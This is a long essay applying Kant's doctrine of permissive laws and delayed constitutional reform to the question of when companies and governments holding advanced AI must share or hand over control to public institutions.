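# Who decides when reform is due, and how delay becomes endless: Kant's permissive laws and the stewards of advanced AI

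## The duty to reform and the question of timing

In his theory of law and the state, the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that a ruler who holds power under a defective constitution has a duty to improve it. The ruler may wait until reform can succeed, but Kant left it largely to the ruler to judge when that is, and a ruler who sets his own deadline can keep moving it. Companies and governments that hold advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now have similar discretion. They cite safety and competition as reasons not to share control of it yet, and for the most part they also decide how long to wait.

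### Why people need public law

Kant starts from a single right, freedom, which everyone has simply by being human. Freedom here means independence from other people's choices. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains, the right covers only as much freedom as can coexist with the same freedom for everyone else.

Suppose two honest neighbours live where there are no courts or legislature, and both claim the same field on decent grounds. In *The Science of Right*, Kant held that they still do wrong by choosing to stay in this situation, because each can only do what seems right to him and no judge has the authority to settle the dispute. Kant did think that people like to lord it over one another, but his argument applies even to people of perfect goodwill.

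Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, distinguishes three problems. First, someone who fences an unclaimed field puts everyone else under a new duty to keep off, and it is unclear how one person's act could bind people who had no part in it. Second, a right entitles its holder to compel others, but no private person can enforce it in everyone's name. Third, if neighbours disagree about where the boundary runs, neither has to defer to the other's reading. A legislature, an executive and a court can solve these problems only because they act for everyone. Ripstein adds that even if an arrangement benefits everyone in the long run, it does not follow that any particular person must submit to it, a point that matters a good deal for AI.

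The way out is what Kant called a rightful condition, in which public law, made and applied on behalf of everyone, settles what each person may do. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant treated life under such laws as the precondition of every other outward duty people owe one another. People who cannot avoid each other's company must enter this condition, and they may compel anyone who refuses to join. Until then, they have only a provisional claim to what they hold. Guyer (2025), in *Morality, Right, and Responsibility*, stresses that even a provisional claim is demanding. A first occupier has one only if he occupies the field "with a view to" bringing public law about, so a settler who never intends to submit his claim to a court does not qualify.

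Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, read Kant as requiring reform to end in a definite constitutional form, a republic. By this Kant meant a government that separates the power to make laws from the power to carry them out. He called a government despotic if the same ruler did both. His republic need not be a democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a single monarch can legislate for the people by taking up their point of view, though Kant thought elected representatives better. He also denied the vote to women, servants and others who depended on someone else for a living.

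Law made "on behalf of everyone" can mean law that everyone could accept or law that everyone helped make. A well-meaning ruler will tend to prefer the first reading, since he can satisfy it without giving anything up.

### Authority that nobody chose

Existing states fall short of this standard, and many began in conquest or accident. Kant held that their subjects must still obey the existing legislative power, "be its origin what it may". He thought that any state, however flawed, provides common law better than no state does, and that rebels destroy the law they have before they can replace it. He also argued that if the people judged a dispute with the sovereign, they would be judges in their own cause. This position is hard to accept when a regime murders its own subjects, and it is difficult to see what such a regime has in common with a merely flawed legal order.

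For ordinary flawed states, however, Kant attached a duty to the authority. He granted that a defective constitution sometimes has to change, and he assigned the change to the sovereign. Guyer infers that, since rulers tend to come to power through some chain of historical events, their duty to maintain the legal order becomes a duty to make a less just state more just. Nobody stands above them to enforce it. Kant recognized this difficulty as early as 1784, observing that the master who is supposed to straighten everyone else comes from the same crooked wood. Reform therefore has a weak basis, since Guyer concludes that only the ruler's own respect for morality can bring it about.

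Kant asked heads of state to consider how they could remedy defects "as soon as possible", even if this hurt their own interests. In the meantime, an autocrat should govern in a republican spirit, treating people according to laws they would give themselves if they had the chance. This is better than governing badly, but it leaves the autocrat in power.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, more recently reached a similar conclusion without the ban on rebellion. He held that everyone has a natural duty of justice to support just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help bring about just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when doing so is not too burdensome. "Natural" means that the duty does not depend on a promise, a vote or a benefit received. Waldron (1993) draws on Kant to defend this idea in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*. If people may not remain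 in a lawless condition, they are not free to withhold support for law.

The philosopher A. John Simmons thought an organisation could not impose itself on people in this way, and he offered a counterexample. He imagined that some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, run it with scrupulous fairness, and send philosophers across the country a bill, which surely none of them has to pay.

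Waldron replies that the Institute is just in its internal workings but isn't doing anything that justice demands, since helping philosophers is merely nice. He is prepared to say that people might owe the money if the Institute had been founded to help the homeless, if justice really required that help, and if it were the only body providing it effectively. He admits that this result is uncomfortable. On his view, such a body must be just and able to do the job, and there must be good reason to recognise it rather than a rival as the one to do it. That reason can be popular support or simply the fact that the body already dominates the territory.

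Waldron confines himself to just institutions. Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, considers how just an institution must be before the duty applies. Rawls's formula covers institutions that are as just as one can reasonably expect in the circumstances, so an imperfect authority can qualify. But his duty also requires the people who must support existing institutions to push for just ones that do not exist yet. It seems to follow that an authority nobody chose has its best claim to support while it secures some justice and is moving toward more. Once it stops making progress, that claim weakens, even if its daily conduct is as good as before.

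### The holders of advanced AI

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said that power had concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". He had already told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). Guyer's description of rulers as people who find themselves in power fits Amodei's account rather well.

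Several of these companies also say they act for humanity as a whole. In this report, a steward is a company or government that controls advanced AI and says it holds that control for others, whether or not that claim is true.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that AI companies write the "constitutions" of their models, the principles they train the models to follow, along with the safety rules that shape what people around the world can say and find out through them. He calls this "de facto public authority" without the usual routes of public authorisation. The same company both writes the rules and carries them out, which Kant would have called despotism in a state. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes a related complaint, that AI companies can interfere with what people do and think, while those people have no matching power over the companies. It draws on the republican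 tradition in political thought, which counts people as unfree when they live under a power they cannot check.

Abiri thinks good conduct would not cure this. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) puts the normative claim bluntly: "Seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". Abiri's evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public went on asking why a handful of firms should set the terms. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about content, could make those decisions look fairer, but it could not explain why Meta should have the power to make them. Abiri defines legitimacy as the belief, among people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. The platform record shows that people withheld that belief, but Ripstein's point about long-run advantage is more useful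 for judging whether they were right to do so.

The comparison between a steward and a Kantian ruler is limited because a company is not a sovereign. It operates under states that can tax it, regulate it or break it up, and Kant's ban on resisting the sovereign does not protect it from them. A company also does worse than an ordinary government on Waldron's tests. Several companies compete, so none of them is the obvious body to recognise, and states already claim the job of doing justice in every territory where the companies operate. If a steward has a moral claim to stay in charge for now, it looks more like the homelessness institute's claim that it is doing something justice requires and nobody else is yet able to do. This is a factual claim, which could be true now and stop being true later.

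The comparison is stronger where public law cannot constrain the steward. *Digital Domination* predicts that national institutions will be largely powerless against the most serious abuses, and looks to supranational bodies such as the European Union. Where the steward is a government, Kant's argument needs little adjustment.

### What reform would mean

For a steward, the mildest reform is independent oversight. Outsiders inspect the models and the company's decisions, and in a strong version they can stop a release. Public authorisation goes further. A legislature or another body that people recognise as their own sets the principles the models must follow, and people can challenge those principles and have them changed. Control itself can also move, for instance if the company's board gains public seats with real votes, or if a public institution takes custody of the models.

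In practice, a steward can accept some of these measures without giving up control. An inspector who can only publish a report leaves the steward's power intact, and so does a public consultation if the company designs it and can disregard the results. In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write principles for a model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* credits the experiment with proving that participatory drafting is technically feasible, but still insists that authority over AI belong to public institutions. A handover transfers a steward's control to, or shares it with, a body that answers to the people affected. Oversight and authorisation count toward a handover only to the extent that the outside body can overrule the steward.

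### Delaying AI and delaying handover

Most public argument about timing in AI is about whether companies should build or release more capable systems now or later. A separate question is when companies should give up control over those systems. The two are easy to confuse because people use "delay" for both.

A company could halt all training for a year and still be the only party with a say in what happens afterwards. It could also release a new model every week without giving anyone outside the company a vote. A parliament could take over a laboratory and order it to go faster. A company could publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and allow others to run it. That would end its exclusive control without a handover, because control would pass to whoever downloaded the file.

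Reasons to delay releasing a model don't automatically justify a delay in giving up control over it. The fact that a model may be dangerous is a reason to hold it back, but it is a reason to keep control only if every available recipient would manage the danger worse than the present holder does. Safety tests on the model can't establish this, because it is a claim about institutions. The same distinction applies to the argument from competition. A company that slows down may fall behind its rivals, but sharing decisions with a public body would put it behind only if the sharing slowed it down or exposed its secrets, which may happen but needs to be shown.

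A steward may sometimes have good reason to delay handing over control. Transferring it to a body that lacks expertise, or that a single faction has captured, might defeat the purpose of the transfer. Kant allowed for such cases with what he called permissive laws, prohibitions that include the conditions under which compliance may wait. *Toward Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 sketch of a treaty among states, has an article that requires states to abolish standing armies "eventually" but sets no date. A head of state could sincerely endorse that article and keep his army until he died. A steward could likewise accept the duty to hand over control, yet keep that control for as long as it finds the world's institutions unready. Both could delay indefinitely without ever refusing to reform, so the question remains of who decides when a justified delay must end.

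## How a permissive law allows delay and what limits it

*Toward Perpetual Peace* opens with six "preliminary articles" that states would have to adopt before a lasting peace could begin. Kant thought rulers could delay carrying out three of them, and his explanation is the main source for his idea of a permissive law. It is fairly precise about what justifies a delay but much less precise about when the delay ends.

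### Which articles can wait

Article 1 rules out any peace settlement in which a party secretly saves a grievance for a later war. Article 2 forbids one state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. Article 3 requires standing armies to disappear gradually, and article 4 forbids states to borrow money to pursue their quarrels abroad. Article 5 forbids forcible interference in another state's constitution and government. Article 6 bans methods of war, such as assassination and poisoning, that would leave the two sides unable to trust each other afterwards.

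Kant regarded all six articles as prohibitions but did not give them the same deadline. Articles 1, 5 and 6 apply whatever the circumstances, and a ruler who is breaking one must stop at once. A ruler may delay carrying out Articles 2, 3 and 4 if circumstances call for it, "as long as one does not lose sight of the end" that justifies the delay. Kant added that such delays are not exceptions to the rule. It still binds the ruler, who can choose only when to comply.

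Kant said little about why he divided the articles this way, but there is a pattern. A ruler can stop hiring assassins tomorrow and have nothing left to dismantle. But if he already has a province, an army or a war debt, disposing of it takes time and can go wrong. Delay would also defeat the purpose of article 1, in which Kant tried to distinguish peace from a ceasefire. A ruler who promised to give up his secret grounds for war in ten years' time would have agreed only to a ceasefire.

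### The annexed state

Kant worked through only Article 2 as an example of delay. He thought of a state as a society of people that only the state itself may command or dispose of. He compared annexing a state to grafting a tree with its own roots on to another tree, and said it turned a moral person into a thing. He was objecting to the European habit of acquiring countries through dynastic alliances, as if states could marry each other.

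Suppose a king holds a country that his grandfather inherited. Article 2 clearly stops him from acquiring another. Kant took it to imply that he must also restore the freedom of the country he holds, though not necessarily right away. He may wait so that haste doesn't defeat the rule's purpose.

Kant gave no example of such haste, but we can construct one. The king's officials run the country's courts, collect its taxes and guard its border. If he withdraws them all overnight, the inhabitants may have no government and a stronger neighbour may invade, which would leave them no freer than before. So the king may stay on while the country sets up its own courts and treasury. He may not stay on because the taxes are useful to him or because his heirs would be angry, since neither affects whether the restoration would succeed.

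The king also may not postpone the restoration to what Kant called a "nonexistent date". Kant borrowed the joke from the emperor Augustus, who used to put things off to the Greek calends. The calends were the first day of a Roman month, and the Greeks had no such day, so a debtor who promised to pay then would never pay. A king who promises to leave when the country is ready, but never finds it ready, may have chosen such a date without admitting it, perhaps even to himself. Kant ruled out this kind of delay in principle, but he offered no way to tell, in the tenth year or the fortieth, whether the king still has a real date in mind.

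Brecher (2025) argues in *Kant on Permissive Law* that other states may not force the king to restore the country's freedom immediately, and that he may rightfully resist if they try. The reasoning covers anyone who might interfere with a permitted act, so it presumably also covers the inhabitants, who have the most to lose from a long delay.

### A permission inside a prohibition

The term "permissive law" troubled Kant because it seems contradictory. A law makes an action necessary and a permission leaves it optional, so a law permitting an action would seem to require something that nobody has to do. He answered that the prohibition and the permission can apply to different actions. Article 2 prohibits rulers from acquiring states from now on, but permits them to keep for a while those they already have.

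Kant also complained that legislators tend to forbid something and then add exceptions as awkward cases turn up. No principle governs the list of exceptions, so nothing stops it from growing. He wanted lawmakers to write the conditions for an exemption into the prohibition itself, ideally with the precision of a mathematical formula. He was sorry that people had so quickly given up on a prize question set by Count Windischgrätz, who had asked how to draw up property contracts so clear that they could never lead to a lawsuit.

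Article 2 falls well short of this ideal. Kant included the condition that haste would defeat the purpose, but nobody can apply it like a formula because it requires judgement about political circumstances. His demand still limits the reasons a ruler can give for delay. The ruler has to point to a condition that the rule contained from the start, and he can't add a new excuse whenever the old one no longer holds.

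Brecher traces the idea to the textbooks by Alexander Baumgarten and Gottfried Achenwall that Kant used for his lectures. In those books, a permissive law allowed one person to do something and forbade everyone else to interfere. Kant kept the ban on interference but addressed the main prohibition to the same person who receives the permission. The king may keep the country for now, but article 2 obliges him to let it go, so he has no freestanding right to keep it.

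### When an unjust constitution may stand

Kant returned to permissive laws in his first appendix and applied them to a ruler's own constitution. He thought rulers must remedy defects as soon as possible, but that it was absurd to demand they correct every fault at once, since they might break up the state before a better constitution was available. In a footnote he therefore allowed an unjust system of public law to stand until everything is "ripe for a complete change", or until peaceful means have brought it closer to ripeness. Circumstances are ripe when a reform can go ahead without defeating its own purpose.

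The Cambridge edition, which Brecher quotes, translates the phrase as "complete overthrow", while an older version of the appendix, *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, has "complete reform". In both, only the complete change has to wait, and Kant makes it a duty in the same footnote to pursue reforms under existing circumstances. So a king who thinks his people aren't ready to elect a legislature can't use that as a reason to keep telling judges how to decide cases.

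Kant allowed delay because he thought any legal constitution, even one that conforms to right only slightly, is better than none, a reason he also gave against rebellion. He expected early constitutions to be bad. Many individuals may each want to live under law, but their separate wishes don't amount to a common will, so in practice somebody has to found the state by force. A founder who has just won power is unlikely to let the people write their own constitution.

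The premise seems right for ordinary flawed states, but it compares an existing order only with anarchy. It therefore supports delay only when reform would put the legal order itself at risk, and many reforms carry no such risk. A king who lets an elected assembly approve taxes may get a foolish assembly, but the courts will keep working. Kant wrote that anarchy is "precisely what a hasty reform would lead to", but he gave no evidence there for this empirical claim. Brecher, who refers to earlier work by the Kant scholar Reinhard Brandt, thinks that Kant probably had in mind the hasty reforms of Joseph II in Austria. That single case doesn't show how often monarchs reform too slowly.

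Danger from abroad could also justify waiting. Kant held that nobody can require a state to give up its constitution, even a despotic one, while other states might swallow it, and he conceded that despotism makes a state stronger against foreign enemies. This permission is harder to end, because a king can make his people readier for self-government by training judges and opening schools, but he can't make his neighbours harmless. Kant also didn't say how serious the danger has to be.

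Kant's permission to postpone reform while neighbouring states are dangerous is hard to reconcile with his own account of war. Elsewhere in *Toward Perpetual Peace* he argued that republics go to war reluctantly, because the citizens who decide on a war have to fight it and pay for it, whereas a ruler who owns the state gives up none of his feasts or hunts. If that is right, every despot who postpones reform for this reason remains a danger to his neighbours. Each could truthfully cite the others as his reason to wait, so none would ever have to reform.

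### Five limits on delay

Kant did not draw up a list of limits, but his texts support five.

The ruler may delay complying, but the prohibition stays in force while he waits. The king in the example could not sell the country to another state's ruler or leave it to him in a will, because either transfer would be a new acquisition of the kind article 2 forbids.

The delay must also serve the reform, so inconvenience to the ruler does not justify it. Some delays have mixed motives. A king might sincerely believe that the country needs another five years and also enjoy the revenue. Kant did not discuss such cases, but it seems reasonable to ask whether the king would still want the five years if the revenue went to the country's new treasury.

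While he waits, the ruler has to work toward the change. Kant demanded "at a minimum" that he wholeheartedly accept that change is necessary, so that he constantly pursues the best constitution. This demand is weak in one way, because nobody else can observe what a ruler wholeheartedly accepts. But constant pursuit has visible results, and after ten years a sincere king should be able to point to new courts, schools or councils. A passive ruler could quote Kant's remark that things may ripen of themselves, but the same footnote also contains the duty to pursue reform.

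The delay must end, though Kant said so outright only about article 2. His word about constitutions was "until", which implies an end but allows a very distant one. Brecher treats the two cases alike and holds that a ruler may postpone constitutional change only as long as postponing it is necessary to make the change possible. This is a sensible reading, and Kant elsewhere attacked people who say that a nation is not yet ripe for freedom. Still, a ruler could respect every other limit and break this one by sincerely preparing his people for self-government all his life and never judging the preparation complete.

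The remaining limit concerns when the ruler acquired what he holds. Kant let states keep for a time those acquisitions that public opinion in all states had considered lawful when they made them. He called such possession "honest", although it was not lawful. The permission does not cover new acquisitions, or anything a person takes in the same way once civil law is in force. Taking such a thing injures others, and the person must give it up as soon as its unlawfulness comes to light. A king who annexes a second country the year after accepting article 2 must therefore return it immediately, even if he has good reason to keep the first a little longer.

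The relevant public opinion was that of states that bought and inherited one another. Probably no one had asked the people who lived in them, and an annexed population may have thought the annexation wrong from the start. Kant's test is understandable but lenient, because it excuses a ruler for sharing his peers' errors.

Kant applied this test explicitly only to article 2. There is a hint of it in the Yale translation of the appendix, which refers to constitutional flaws that "could not have been foreseen". That wording would exclude a ruler who knowingly builds a new injustice into the constitution and then asks for time to remove it. But the older translation has only a "remediable defect", so the wording is weak evidence. A better argument is that the permission exists to let rulers gradually give up what they acquired in good faith, and a ruler who keeps adding to his holdings is not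 using it for that purpose.

This limit would seriously constrain a steward of advanced AI. AI companies gained much of their present control while governments and the public regarded building models as ordinary business, and a company could reasonably call that honest possession. It would have a weaker claim to control it acquired after declaring that no private company ought to have so much. The comparison is loose, since Kant was writing about acquisitions that a law forbids and companies mostly acquire their power legally. But a company that says it is waiting to share control, yet expands its control in the meantime, cannot rely on a permission that covers only what it already had.

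### What the ruler has to justify

Scholars disagree about what a permissive law does to the wrong it allows to continue. Their dispute is mainly about how to interpret Kant, but the answer affects who has to justify what while reform is delayed.

According to Brecher, Brandt's influential 1982 essay argued that a permissive law provisionally permits something that remains prohibited as such. It can let force take the place of right for a time, and stop others from enforcing rightful claims, because legal institutions would otherwise never arise. On this reading, the king wrongs the annexed country every day he stays, and the country has to put up with it. He would therefore owe it a continuing explanation and perhaps compensation. The drawback is that Brandt's reading accepts wrongdoing as a legitimate route to justice, an idea that has often appealed to rulers.

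Brecher rejects Brandt's reading because, if the permission is part of the prohibition, the same law both forbids an act and permits it. Brecher proposes instead that a permissive law is a conditional licence. The king does nothing wrong by staying while its conditions hold, but he breaks the law if he stays when they don't. Since the prohibition is the starting point, he would have to show that the conditions hold, but once he had, he would owe nobody an apology. This view makes the permission firmer, and a great deal depends on who decides whether the conditions hold.

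Kant's remarks on drafting, and his denial that he was making exceptions, favour Brecher. A defender of Brandt could point to the footnote in the appendix, where Kant described the public law that a ruler may leave in place as "tainted with injustice". Brecher answers that Kant was permitting the ruler to defer the change, and did so because the injustice could not end in any other way. This seems right about the ruler, but the people living under the constitution suffer the same injustice whether or not he does wrong by keeping it.

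Byrd and Hruschka (2012), in *The permissive law in the Doctrine of Right*, think that Kant had two notions of a permissive law. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, they read it as something like a justification for doing what is otherwise prohibited. In the later *Doctrine of Right* (also translated as *The Science of Right*), they find a narrower sense of "permitted", which covers only acts that no law commands or forbids. On their reading, a permissive law there gives such an act a legal effect, which would explain how the first settler to occupy a field can oblige everyone else to keep off it.

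If political power worked like the field, a ruler would have nothing to excuse at the outset, and his critics would have to show what was wrong with his position. But Byrd and Hruschka give no support to a ruler who argues this way about an unjust constitution, because they apply the power-conferring notion only to the later book.

Brecher denies that there are two notions. The dispute is partly about how to read two German words in the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, the book that contains the *Doctrine of Right*. Kant wrote that a permissive law would "nicht allemal" concern an indifferent act. Hruschka takes this to mean "not always", so that some indifferent acts would need a permissive law. Brecher takes it to mean "certainly not", and points out that Kant never explained which indifferent acts would need one. Brecher also doesn't think that claiming a field is indifferent,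 because without the permissive law, a settler who kept other people off land he was not physically holding would wrong them.

Klein (2022), in *Permissive Laws and Teleology in Kant's Juridical and Political Philosophy*, argues that current readings do not fully explain Kant's varied uses of the concept, and ties permissive laws to the goal they serve. If the goal governs the permission, a ruler would have to keep showing that his delay was bringing a just constitution closer, and would lose the permission when it stopped doing so. This requirement fits Kant's warning about losing sight of the end, but it may be too easy to satisfy, because a ruler with a sufficiently distant goal can describe almost any delay as progress toward it. Brecher objects, more technically, that Klein models permissive laws on the postulates in Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason*, which are theoretical judgements,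 whereas permissive laws are rules of conduct.

The readings differ less about a ruler who is late with reform than the dispute suggests. Brandt, Brecher, and Byrd and Hruschka all find a prohibition underlying the permission in *Toward Perpetual Peace*. The burden of justification therefore falls on the ruler who delays, not on subjects who are impatient for reform.

### Provisional right and political transition

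Some recent Kantians use another of Kant's ideas, provisional right, as a general guide to politics in imperfect conditions. They extend the word "provisional" to duties and to unjust arrangements that people may tolerate on the way to something better. Critics object that Kant called only acquired rights provisional, such as the settler's claim to his field, and meant that these rights are inconclusive until public law can decide disputes over them.

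Kant argued that people must be able to acquire things even before there is a state. If no external thing could rightfully belong to anyone, people would have to leave usable things unused even where using them was compatible with everyone's freedom, and freedom would then block its own exercise. This argument may support a settler's claim to his field, but it has nothing to do with the pace of reform, so a king can't use it to work out when to free a province or share his power.

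The objection seems sound, but it still permits delay, since its defenders accept that *Toward Perpetual Peace* allows gradual reform as a matter of prudence. Under it, however, a ruler cannot justify keeping his position for now just by calling it provisional. He still has to show that attempting reform now would defeat its own purpose.

Brecher nonetheless sees a close resemblance between the settler's field and the annexed state, because both permissions apply to a situation that people have a duty to leave. But the settler may keep others off his field only until they agree to set up public law, and that decision is theirs. Kant named no comparable event that ends a ruler's permission to postpone reform, and only the ruler seems to be in a position to declare that reform is due.

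## Why the ruler judges the timing, and what checks Kant leaves

Kant leaves rulers to decide when reform is due because he ruled out everyone else who might decide; he did not argue that rulers are good judges of this. Most of the checks he offered work only if the ruler is honest and willing to listen.

### Why nobody else can decide

Kant denied the people any right to resist, even though those waiting for a reform might seem well placed to say when it is late. Guyer finds two arguments for this in Kant besides the danger of anarchy. One is that people may not rebel in order to be happier, because making them happy is not the state's business. Guyer notes that this is irrelevant to people who rebel against injustice. The better argument is that an authority would not be sovereign if the constitution let the people use force against it. The people would not be sovereign either, so nobody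 could settle a dispute between them and the authority, and there would really be no state.

A court with power over the sovereign raises a similar difficulty. If it could order a king to call elections by June, the court would be the highest authority, and somebody would have to make sure the judges did their own duty. Kant thought that such a chain has to end with people nobody can coerce, so the ruler has a duty to reform that nobody can enforce.

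Kant's republic contains some internal checks. Taylor, in *The Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Essay "What Is Enlightenment?"*, points out that its legislature may depose the head of the executive or reform his administration, though it may not punish him. Some modern Kantians add a judicial check. *A Kantian system of constitutional justice* (2017) makes a constitutional court the trustee of the regime and has it supervise how other officials treat people's rights. But an absolute monarch faces no independent legislature or court. The reform he is postponing is the separation of powers, which would largely solve the problem of timing.

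Kant's subjects may not even be entitled to an opinion that counts on when reform is due. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant considers people who think a war tax is unjust because the war is unnecessary. He replies that it is not for them to judge whether the war is necessary, and that they must treat the tax as rightful because the war might be unavoidable (Gregory 2022, *Kant and Rehberg on political theory and practice*). Kant did not apply this argument to reform, but a ruler easily could, since almost any delay might be necessary.

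### A judge in his own cause

Kant told even honest neighbours to leave the state of nature, because there each is judge in his own cause. An autocrat who has a duty to share his power is in the same position. He stands to lose by the reform, yet he decides whether circumstances are ripe for it, and nobody may overrule him. His subjects' claim to a better constitution therefore depends on the opinion of one person with a stake in the outcome, which Kant said nobody should have to accept from a neighbour.

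Kant wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that kings should not become philosophers, because possessing power inevitably interferes with the free judgement of reason. Power presumably also interferes with a king's judgement of how long he ought to remain king.

A Kantian can reply that the ruler is not like a neighbour, because he holds a public office and judges in everyone's name. This is reasonable when two farmers disagree about a boundary, since they need an answer and the ruler has no stake in it. It is much less convincing when the question is how long the ruler should keep his own power. Kant described a despot as someone who treats the public will as his private will, so the rulers who most need to reform have the weakest claim to judge in everyone's name.

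Somebody must have the last word on each question, but it doesn't have to be the same person for all of them. A king could keep deciding about taxes and defence while a panel of judges decided whether the provinces were ready to elect an assembly. He could also dissolve the panel if he disliked its answer, though, and Kant gave nobody the right to stop him.

### Freedom of the pen

Kant called freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights. He argued that a subject must be able to assume that his ruler does not want to wrong him. On that assumption, any injustice must come from the ruler's error or ignorance, and the subject may say so in print. Kant added that a ruler who forbids this keeps himself from learning of problems he would correct. Guyer thinks that rulers must also act on sound criticism.

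This works well against a ruler who delays out of ignorance. If the king believes that a province has no trained judges, its lawyers can publish a list of them. It helps much less when the king has read the list and still thinks it is too early for reform. Kant admired Frederick the Great of Prussia for letting people argue as much as they liked so long as they obeyed, but people can't set a ruler a deadline by arguing if he may ignore them.

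Rulers can also withdraw the freedom that Kant relied on as a safeguard against bad rulers. It had worked mainly under Frederick, a good ruler. Taylor recounts that under Frederick's successor, the authorities censured Kant for his writings on religion and threatened him with "unpleasant measures" if he persisted. Kant promised to write no more on the subject and kept quiet until the king died in 1797.

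Still, a ruler who silences critics makes his case for delay harder to believe. If he says his subjects are too immature to discuss public affairs and then bans them from doing so, he helps keep them immature. Criticism also leaves a record, so readers can compare what the king says about the province this year with what he said ten years ago, even if they can't make him act.

### The publicity test

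In the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant proposed a test that people can apply without knowing much about the circumstances. An action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. A maxim fails the test if it has to stay secret to succeed, or if announcing it would defeat its purpose or inevitably provoke everyone's opposition.

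Kant used the test against rebellion. People founding a state could not announce that they intended to rebel from time to time, because they would be claiming power over the ruler, who would then no longer be the ruler. But the ruler can announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt, because he is strong enough that the announcement does him no harm.

Suppose a king tells his subjects, "I will reform when I judge it safe." If he is sincere, he wants to reform without causing a collapse, and announcing this does not make it harder. Some subjects will think him too cautious, but others will fear disorder as much as he does, so opposition is unlikely to be universal. Kant's treatment of the ruler who threatens rebels also suggests that resentment matters little if the ruler can withstand it. The king therefore passes Kant's publicity test, and he can make the same announcement in good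 faith every year until he dies.

A king who promises reform only to keep people quiet would fail the test, because his plan works only while they don't know about it. But he will make the same speech as the sincere king, and his subjects can't apply the test properly without knowing which king they are listening to.

They also can't catch the sincere king by describing his conduct in more detail. People would certainly object if he announced that he would raise his standard of safety every time the country met it, but he has no such principle. Each year he considers the matter afresh and finds some reason to wait. Kant's test applies to principles, and a series of decisions can produce an endless delay that no one adopted as a principle.

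Kant warned that passing the test does not make a maxim just, because someone with enough power does not need to hide his plans, however unjust. The test is therefore least useful against the people who are most able to delay reform.

One of Kant's examples from international law comes closer to the problem. A state has promised another state a province or a subsidy and finds the promise too burdensome. Its ruler argues that he made the promise as sovereign but may release himself from it as the state's highest official. Kant rejected this argument because other states would keep their distance from a ruler who announced such a policy. A king who promised reform and later released himself in the same way would be no better. But his subjects can't keep their distance unless they emigrate, so he has less to lose by being open about it.

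Kant also offered a positive principle, which he left for another occasion to develop. It holds that any maxim that needs publicity to achieve its aim agrees with both right and politics. "I will reform when I judge it safe" doesn't need publicity. The king would need it if he instead said that he would call an assembly once every province had a working court, and published the list of provinces so that people could hold him to it. The principle seems to favour rulers who state their conditions in advance, although Kant did not say that rulers may act only on maxims of this sort.

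### Whether one age may bind the next

Kant's earlier essay on enlightenment, *An Answer to the Question* (1784), does include a time limit. He asked whether a society of clergymen could swear to keep certain doctrines for ever, and so secure a permanent guardianship over the people. He answered that the contract would be void even if the supreme power ratified it. One age may not stop the next from correcting its knowledge, and a monarch may not impose on a people what it could not impose on itself.

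A people might, however, accept a restrictive arrangement for "a specified short period" while it waited for something better. Everyone would have to be free to criticise it in print, and it would last until the public understood enough to bring a proposal to the crown by general consent. Although the proposal still goes to the crown, this is more demanding than anything in Kant's later account of permissive laws, because the period is specified beforehand and the public's understanding shows when a change is due.

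Kant was discussing churches and did not put a time limit on the monarch's own power, which weakens the case against rulers who stall. A political ruler can also stall without breaking the rule about later generations, because he never has to call his arrangements permanent. He can extend them a year at a time, and his son and grandson can do the same. Their subjects are then hardly better off than if one of these rulers had bound the next age, although none of them did.

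The essay is more useful for judging a ruler's claim that his people aren't ready. Kant described guardians who never let their charges take a step alone and then warn them how dangerous it is to walk. He thought the danger was not so great, since people would learn after a few falls. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he likewise suggested that the theory that people are incapable of anything better may itself produce the evil it predicts. A ruler's subjects may really be inexperienced, but if he has never let them run a town council, he is partly responsible, and he should let them start there.

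### The moral politician

Kant also set a standard for the ruler's character. A moral politician chooses political methods compatible with morality, while a political moralist makes up a morality that suits the statesman. Either may postpone a reform and say the time isn't right, so they can be hard to tell apart from outside.

Kant did give some signs to look for. Political moralists seize what they want and justify it afterwards, and they refuse to admit fault. If such a ruler drives his people to revolt, he blames their obstinacy, and if he conquers a neighbour, he says the neighbour would otherwise have attacked him. He excuses unjust arrangements by claiming human nature is incapable of anything better.

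That last excuse suggests that subjects could usefully ask whether the ruler's reason for waiting could ever stop being true, though Kant did not put it this way. A king who says that a province has no courts can build some, but if he says that people are naturally unfit to govern themselves, his reason for delay will never lapse. Subjects won't catch every staller this way, because a ruler can give good temporary reasons and find a new one whenever the last has lapsed.

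Kant compared two ways to get the timing of reform wrong. He conceded that moralists who rush reform will do it badly, but he expected experience to bring them gradually back to a better course. He thought politicians who use human nature as an excuse for delay make improvement impossible. If he is right, haste is easier to correct than delay. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that hasty reform leads to anarchy. Perhaps he meant that only some reforms lead to anarchy when rushed. But then a ruler who delays ought to show that his reform is one of them.

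### Whether any constitution could do better

Kant's defenders can fairly say that this problem is not unique to him. Guyer argues that legal institutions cannot guarantee justice unless the people who run them act morally. If we appoint someone to judge the ruler's timing, we have to trust that person too.

This shows that no arrangement is safe, but some may still be safer than others. Kant thought that even a race of intelligent devils could organise a state by setting their powers against one another so that the harmful effects cancelled out. Officials who check each other don't need an incorruptible person above them. They might collude, but relying on several people with opposed interests still seems better than relying on one person's conscience. Guyer answers that devils could work out such a constitution but could not be relied on to create it. He is probably right, so the monarch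 still has to introduce checks on himself.

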